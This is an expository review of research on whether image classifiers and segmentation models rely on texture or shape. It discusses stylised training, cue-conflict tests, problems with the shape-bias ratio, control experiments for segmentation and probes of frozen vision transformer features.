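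An image classifier can also have a stronger shape bias without being more robust to damaged images. Heinert and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on stylised photographs from ImageNet. Its shape bias was 0.67, compared with 0.36 for a standard ResNet-101, but its relative robustness to damaged images was slightly lower, at 0.63 compared with 0.67. The standard network was pretrained, so the two may also differ in other details of their training.

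In an earlier study of classification, *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2021), Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues found that part of the benefit of stylised training came from signals that people can't see. They trained a network to recognise materials from photographs and from copies restyled by a method that learns particular artists' styles. Its accuracy on noisy images rose from 43.7% to 61.9%. When they removed the finest detail from the stylised copies, which left them looking the same at a glance, accuracy fell back to 45.8%. For a dataset of objects, the same step removed only about a third of the gain. The restyling method was not AdaIN, but the result shows that stylised training can improve robustness for reasons unrelated to shape.

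Lin and colleagues also found that, with enough data, using ordinary photographs as the style pictures worked about as well as using paintings, provided the photographs differed enough from the picture being restyled.

#### The adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack alters an image slightly so that a model makes mistakes. Hamscher and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the model's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. In most cases the models trained on stylised images kept more of their accuracy. The improvement reached 58% for attacks meant to cause any error and 61% for attacks meant to produce a particular wrong class. DeepLabV3+ did best when only a quarter or half of the cells in its training images were stylised, even though those versions had less shape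 bias than the ones trained on fully stylised images.

This method is a weak attack because it takes only one step. It calculates the directions once, on the original image, and they may no longer be right after a large change. SegFormer's accuracy under targeted attacks even rose as the changes got larger, which the researchers see as a sign of overshooting. An attack that recalculates the directions after every small step would be a stricter test, and the models might lose much of their advantage.

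### Would the gain carry over to unfamiliar surfaces?

Noise and blur affect the whole picture and leave a horse recognisably brown and hairy, so they don't give the object a new texture. The smoothed images are more relevant to the question, but they remove texture without replacing it. A model may segment a smoothed horse correctly and still fail on one covered in brushstrokes, because the strokes add edges inside the object.

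Hamscher and colleagues did not test their models on stylised images or on objects made of unusual materials. A test on stylised images would need different paintings from those used in training. Cityscapes has 2,975 training images, each divided into 16 cells, so a model sees nearly 48,000 stylised patches and could learn what AdaIN's version of a painting generally looks like.

*Semantic Segmentation in Art Paintings* (2022) comes closest to testing segmentation on unseen styles. It adapts a segmentation model to paintings from four movements, such as Impressionism and Expressionism, without using labelled paintings. It reports better results than other methods on those movements and on movements not used in the adaptation. But painters change shapes, colours and lighting as well as texture, so these results can't isolate the effect of texture.

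The gain may not carry over to other photographs. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, training on stylised images lowered accuracy on photographs from new sources, from 41.3% to 34.5% for materials and from 82.6% to 77.4% for objects. They suggest that because a stylised copy has the same viewpoint and lighting as the original photograph, the network sees each viewpoint and lighting condition twice as often and overfits to them. Training on real paintings, which show new scenes, raised accuracy.

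The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could divide a collection of paintings into two groups with clearly different styles, train one segmentation model on ordinary photographs and another on photographs restyled with the first group, and test both on photographs restyled with the second. They would also need to test both models on photographs passed through AdaIN without a new style. If the second model outperformed the first by the same margin on both test sets, it would have learned to cope with the decoder's artefacts, and its advantage on the new styles would be little evidence that it relied less on texture.

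## What does a drop in accuracy on stylised images show about a model's representation?

A drop in accuracy on stylised images does not by itself show that a model relies on texture. People draw that conclusion because stylisation changes the texture but leaves the outlines roughly the same. This reasoning became popular through a test of image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label. Later studies found problems with the test, and most of them affect segmentation too.

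### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a crowd of bottles, from 16 categories. They used Gatys and colleagues' optimisation method to combine these into 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. They then had people and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify each image.

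Naming the cat counts as a shape decision and naming the elephant as a texture decision. The researchers ignored all other answers and calculated

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. All four networks had correctly classified the original photographs and texture pictures, so they could recognise each cue when it appeared alone.

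A cue-conflict test, which combines one object's shape with another's texture, is more informative than a drop in accuracy alone. If a network labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", the skin must have influenced the label, whereas a wrong label on a photograph restyled after a painting could have many causes. Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But the networks were trained on photographs, so they may have failed because their training had not included such images.

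In the same study, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had the correct label among its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary images but only 16.4% of images restyled with AdaIN. After training on restyled images, the same architecture reached 79.0% on restyled images and 82.6% on ordinary ones, and its shape bias rose to 81%. The first network's drop in accuracy therefore shows only what that network had learned from ImageNet, and is little evidence of what a ResNet-50 can learn.

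### Texture in the background

When style transfer gives a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin, it covers the background too, so most of the texture may lie outside the cat. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, gradually faded the background of the cue-conflict images to white. They used a network's internal features instead of labels, comparing a reference image with one of the same shape and one of the same texture. They counted a shape decision when the reference image's features were more similar to those of the same-shape image.

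An ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 2% of cases when texture covered the whole image, but slightly more than half the time when the background was white. A ResNet-50 trained without labels classified by shape almost every time on a white background, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the result.

Even an untrained ResNet-50 usually matched images by shape, perhaps because matching shapes covered the same pixels. When Tartaglini and her co-authors moved the objects to random positions, the results varied more, but the models still matched by shape more than half the time.

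The original finding holds in a weaker form. ResNet-50 was still less biased towards shape than the other trained models, but the size of its bias depended heavily on how much of the picture the texture covered. Segmentation tests have the same problem, since models kept far more of their accuracy on COCO when only the objects were restyled than when the whole photograph was.

### Removing one cue at a time

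A network might label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, yet still recognise an ordinary cat when its fur is smoothed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore weakened one cue at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and weakened texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, removed colour by turning the images grey, or disrupted shape by cutting the images into square patches and shuffling them. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and three networks kept, including CLIP, a model trained on images with captions.

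| Viewer | Smoothed | Grey | 3 × 3 patches shuffled | 6 × 6 patches shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 100% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 92% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 98% | 96% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the contours of parts, and that better training reduces this reliance.

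The comparison between smoothing and shuffling isn't fair, because shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture. When the researchers measured this with nearly the same settings, smoothing left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered ResNet-50's accuracy much further. The researchers also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and these may be unusually easy to recognise after smoothing.

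The result for shuffled patches is stronger evidence that texture alone is not enough for the basic ResNet-50. Each patch is about 37 pixels wide, so fur still looks like fur inside it, yet the model kept only 28% of its accuracy. The false edges between patches may have caused some of that drop.

This shows that such a network doesn't recognise objects by texture alone. It doesn't contradict the finding that networks tend to follow texture when it conflicts with shape. The basic ResNet-50 also lost more accuracy from smoothing than people did, so the difference between people and this network remains.

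Some of the disagreement is about the definitions of texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, but Burgert and colleagues would class the contour of one of those bottles as local shape. A network that responds to a bottle's neck could therefore count as texture-biased in one study and shape-reliant in the other.

The training data matter too. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, smoothing the images substantially reduced its performance on every dataset. Fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, so texture is a more useful cue for recognising them.

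### Problems with the images and the ratio

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the categories networks recognise well from texture tend to be those they recognise well from silhouettes or edge drawings. This suggests that the textures in cue-conflict images contain shape information, since there should be no such correlation if they were free of shape. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because some categories may be easier to recognise from any cue, but many of the example textures also contain visible shapes.

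They also asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in images from the old test and a new one. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures.

This makes the human shape bias of 95.9% harder to interpret, because people may have chosen the cat when they couldn't tell what the texture was. Geirhos and colleagues told one group to ignore shape and name the texture, but this group still showed a substantial shape bias. They concluded that people find shape hard to ignore, but unrecognisable textures would produce the same result. The answer buttons also showed icons of the objects, which Burgert and colleagues think may have encouraged people to answer by shape. The buttons in their own experiment had only words.

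A drop in accuracy is also harder to interpret because style transfer defines texture by the features of one network, VGG-19. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared VGG-19 with three vision transformers. The study generated textures in several ways and had 51 people pick the odd one out of three. The transformers' features predicted people's answers better than VGG-19's did. Textures made from VGG-19's statistics also kept the colours and most of the recognisable content of their source pictures. A style taken from elephant skin may therefore carry more than texture in the narrow sense, and other models may not represent it as VGG-19 does.

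#### What the ratio leaves out

Like the cue-decomposition measure, the shape-bias ratio has the weakness of ignoring how well a network recognises the cues overall. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

Measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. When Kim and colleagues allowed all of the CNNs' ImageNet classes, the output matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. With a restricted set of answers, the figures were 20% and 30%. Applying the shape-bias formula to these averages gives 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and images.

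Kim and colleagues replaced the cue-conflict images with a set that shows pure shape cues and pure texture cues, using ten categories with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture. They score each cue separately as one divided by the rank of the correct label, so a label in second place earns 1/2. Texture contributed 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

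This near balance arises partly because the researchers chose categories that both people and models could recognise. The new test also measures how well a network recognises each cue, rather than which cue determines its answer when cues conflict. A ResNet-50 may still call the elephant-skinned cat an elephant, but the 22% figure depends on the particular images and permitted answers as well as the network.

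The two tests can lead to different conclusions about large pretrained encoders. Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in all the DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models they tested with their new images, but the cue-conflict images showed no clear preference across the OpenCLIP models. Researchers still use the older approach. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses cue-conflict images and a stylised image collection to test whether guidance from a language model affects texture bias.

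### A higher shape bias without better use of shape

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measured the use of overall shape without setting it against texture. They used a diffusion model to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The two pictures contain the same local patterns, so a network has to use the arrangement to name both animals.

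The score is the share of 72 pairs in which a network names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. ResNet-50 scored 17%, a supervised vision transformer 24%, a DINOv2 model 61%, and a SigLIP-family model, trained on images and text, 78%. Networks limited to patches up to 33 pixels wide scored at most 5.5%, so the joins between the pieces aren't enough to identify the animals.

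Stylised training greatly increased shape bias but barely changed the anagram score. Whitening the background of the cue-conflict images raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much, without any change to the networks. A higher shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network represents shape better.

A low anagram score is also hard to interpret. The pictures look painted in black on a grey background, and a network may fail because it isn't used to such pictures. High scores are more convincing, since a network can't get them from local texture alone.

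The original finding that stylised training makes a network rely on shape over texture more often still holds, but the explanation that the network has learned a better representation of whole shapes is in doubt. Stylised training did improve segmentation of smoothed street scenes, but a model can find the edge of a smoothed car without representing how the car's parts fit together.

### From labels to regions

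A cat with elephant skin could reasonably be labelled "cat" or "elephant", but the correct mask is the same either way. If the cat is standing on a lawn, its outline is also the border between elephant skin and grass, so a segmentation model that follows the change in texture will get the region right.

A segmentation model can use texture both to classify an object and to find its border. For example, fur suggests that the object is a cat, and the change from fur to grass suggests where the cat ends. A new texture makes the evidence about class misleading but may leave the evidence about the border intact. Scoring the same masks with and without their class labels shows whether accuracy fell because the model misclassified objects or misplaced their borders.

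If a model's masks get worse when objects are stylised, the model is sensitive to stylisation. The claim that it relies on texture is stronger, because its masks should then also get worse when the familiar texture is removed without a misleading one replacing it. The claim that it can't use shape is stronger still, because it means the model can't find an object from a clear outline even after training on objects with uninformative textures.

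The hypothetical models in the table have the same IoU on ordinary objects and on objects with a new texture, but for different reasons. In the last row, the researchers have frozen the features and retrained the part that produces masks, using other objects with random textures.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original object | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Style transfer at zero strength | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
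| Object filled with its own average colour | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| New texture, outline intact | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New texture, after retraining | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

All three models are sensitive to the new texture. Model A can still outline an object with no texture, so it doesn't need the original texture. The new texture must be causing its errors, perhaps by adding edges inside the object. Model B currently needs some texture, but its features contain enough information to find the object without it. Only model C's results give reason to suspect that its features lack usable information about shape.

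### Which controls separate the explanations?

A model can lose accuracy on stylised images because the texture has changed or because the processing introduces artefacts. Testing it on images processed at zero style strength separates these two effects. Without this test, researchers might attribute the whole drop to texture, although artefacts caused about half of it on restyled COCO objects.

Testing several styles shows whether a result depends on one pattern. If only styles with strong lines lower the score, the added lines explain the drop better than unfamiliar texture in general.

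Filling an object with the average colour of its stylised version tests the effect of that colour, but not of colour variation inside the object. Matching the style picture's colours to the photograph's therefore helps as well.

Filling the object with its own average colour separates sensitivity to texture from reliance on it, as with models A and B. But it also removes the edges inside the object, and a horse filled with one colour looks strange in a photograph. Smoothing changes the object less because it keeps the stronger edges. If a model does well on both versions, it probably doesn't rely on fine texture. If it does badly only on the flat version, it may need the stronger edges inside the object.

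If stylising a whole photograph makes the objects' borders invisible, a model's failure on it is not evidence that the model is unable to use shape. The test needs images in which objects are restyled only inside their masks, plus a set with restyled backgrounds to check for the effect of the pasted edge.

Even when the object's outline is clear in the stylised image, a poor mask doesn't show whether the model's features lack information about shape or whether later layers fail to use it. Telling these apart requires a test of the frozen features.

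### What frozen features still contain

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a test of 25 pretrained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a feature vector for each. The researchers froze the networks and used photographs with one main object to train a simple linear classifier to label each patch as foreground or background. They then filled the object and the background with random textures or flat colours. Unlike style transfer, this method doesn't use a decoder, which can damage the object's outline.

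The table shows the mIoU for five of the networks. For the last column, the researchers trained the classifier on the altered images instead of ordinary photographs.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | New textures and colours | New textures and colours, classifier trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3-L | 0.950 | 0.963 | 0.990 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.926 | 0.916 | 0.976 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.913 | 0.867 | 0.960 |
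| AugReg-B | 0.930 | 0.776 | 0.928 |
| FlexiViT-B | 0.898 | 0.683 | 0.913 |

A classifier trained on the stylised images reached an accuracy of 0.913 with FlexiViT-B's frozen features, so the features still distinguished the object from the background. The original classifier's accuracy fell by more than 0.2 because it used the same features in a way that didn't work on the stylised images. That drop alone would have suggested strong dependence on texture.

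FlexiViT-B and AugReg-B were both trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Most networks trained this way did worse with flat colours than with random textures. If new patterns were misleading them, the random textures should have done more harm than the flat colours. These networks may depend on some texture, as model B does, although flat colours are also unlike anything in a photograph.

#### How much of this is shape?

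A model may score well without representing much about shape. A simple rule that was given the true regions and chose the foreground by area got 94.4% of patches right on the altered images. Nine of the 25 networks scored lower than this with the original classifier. A classifier trained on the altered images may also have learned to use area.

The researchers therefore tested random shapes, some small and some covering more than half of the picture, with background on all sides. The area rule was right for only 66.0% of patches. With classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, BEiT-3-L got 98.6% right and FlexiViT-B got 78.7%. All 25 networks beat the simple rules. Being surrounded by background is a property of the layout, so these results are better evidence that the features contain information about shape.

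Convexity was a weaker cue. When a curved line divided the picture into a bulging region and a hollow one, with the bulging side counted as the foreground, the best network labelled only 73.0% of patches correctly. Its classifier reached 97.7% after training on such images, so the features contained the information, but the classifier trained on photographs had made little use of it.

These results are weaker evidence about exact outlines, because the researchers excluded every patch that contained both object and background. The patches are 14 or 16 pixels wide, and a segmentation model has to place the border inside the excluded ones. A network could therefore do very well on this test and still have too little detail for an accurate mask.

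The result also differs from what Dittadi and colleagues found for slots, where retraining on restyled objects did not significantly improve predictions of their properties. A slot compresses a whole object into one vector, while a vision transformer keeps a vector for every patch, so a slot may lose information that patch features retain. The two studies also used different training images and prediction targets. Running both tests on a slot model built on DINOv2 would show whether the model loses information about a restyled object when it forms its slots.
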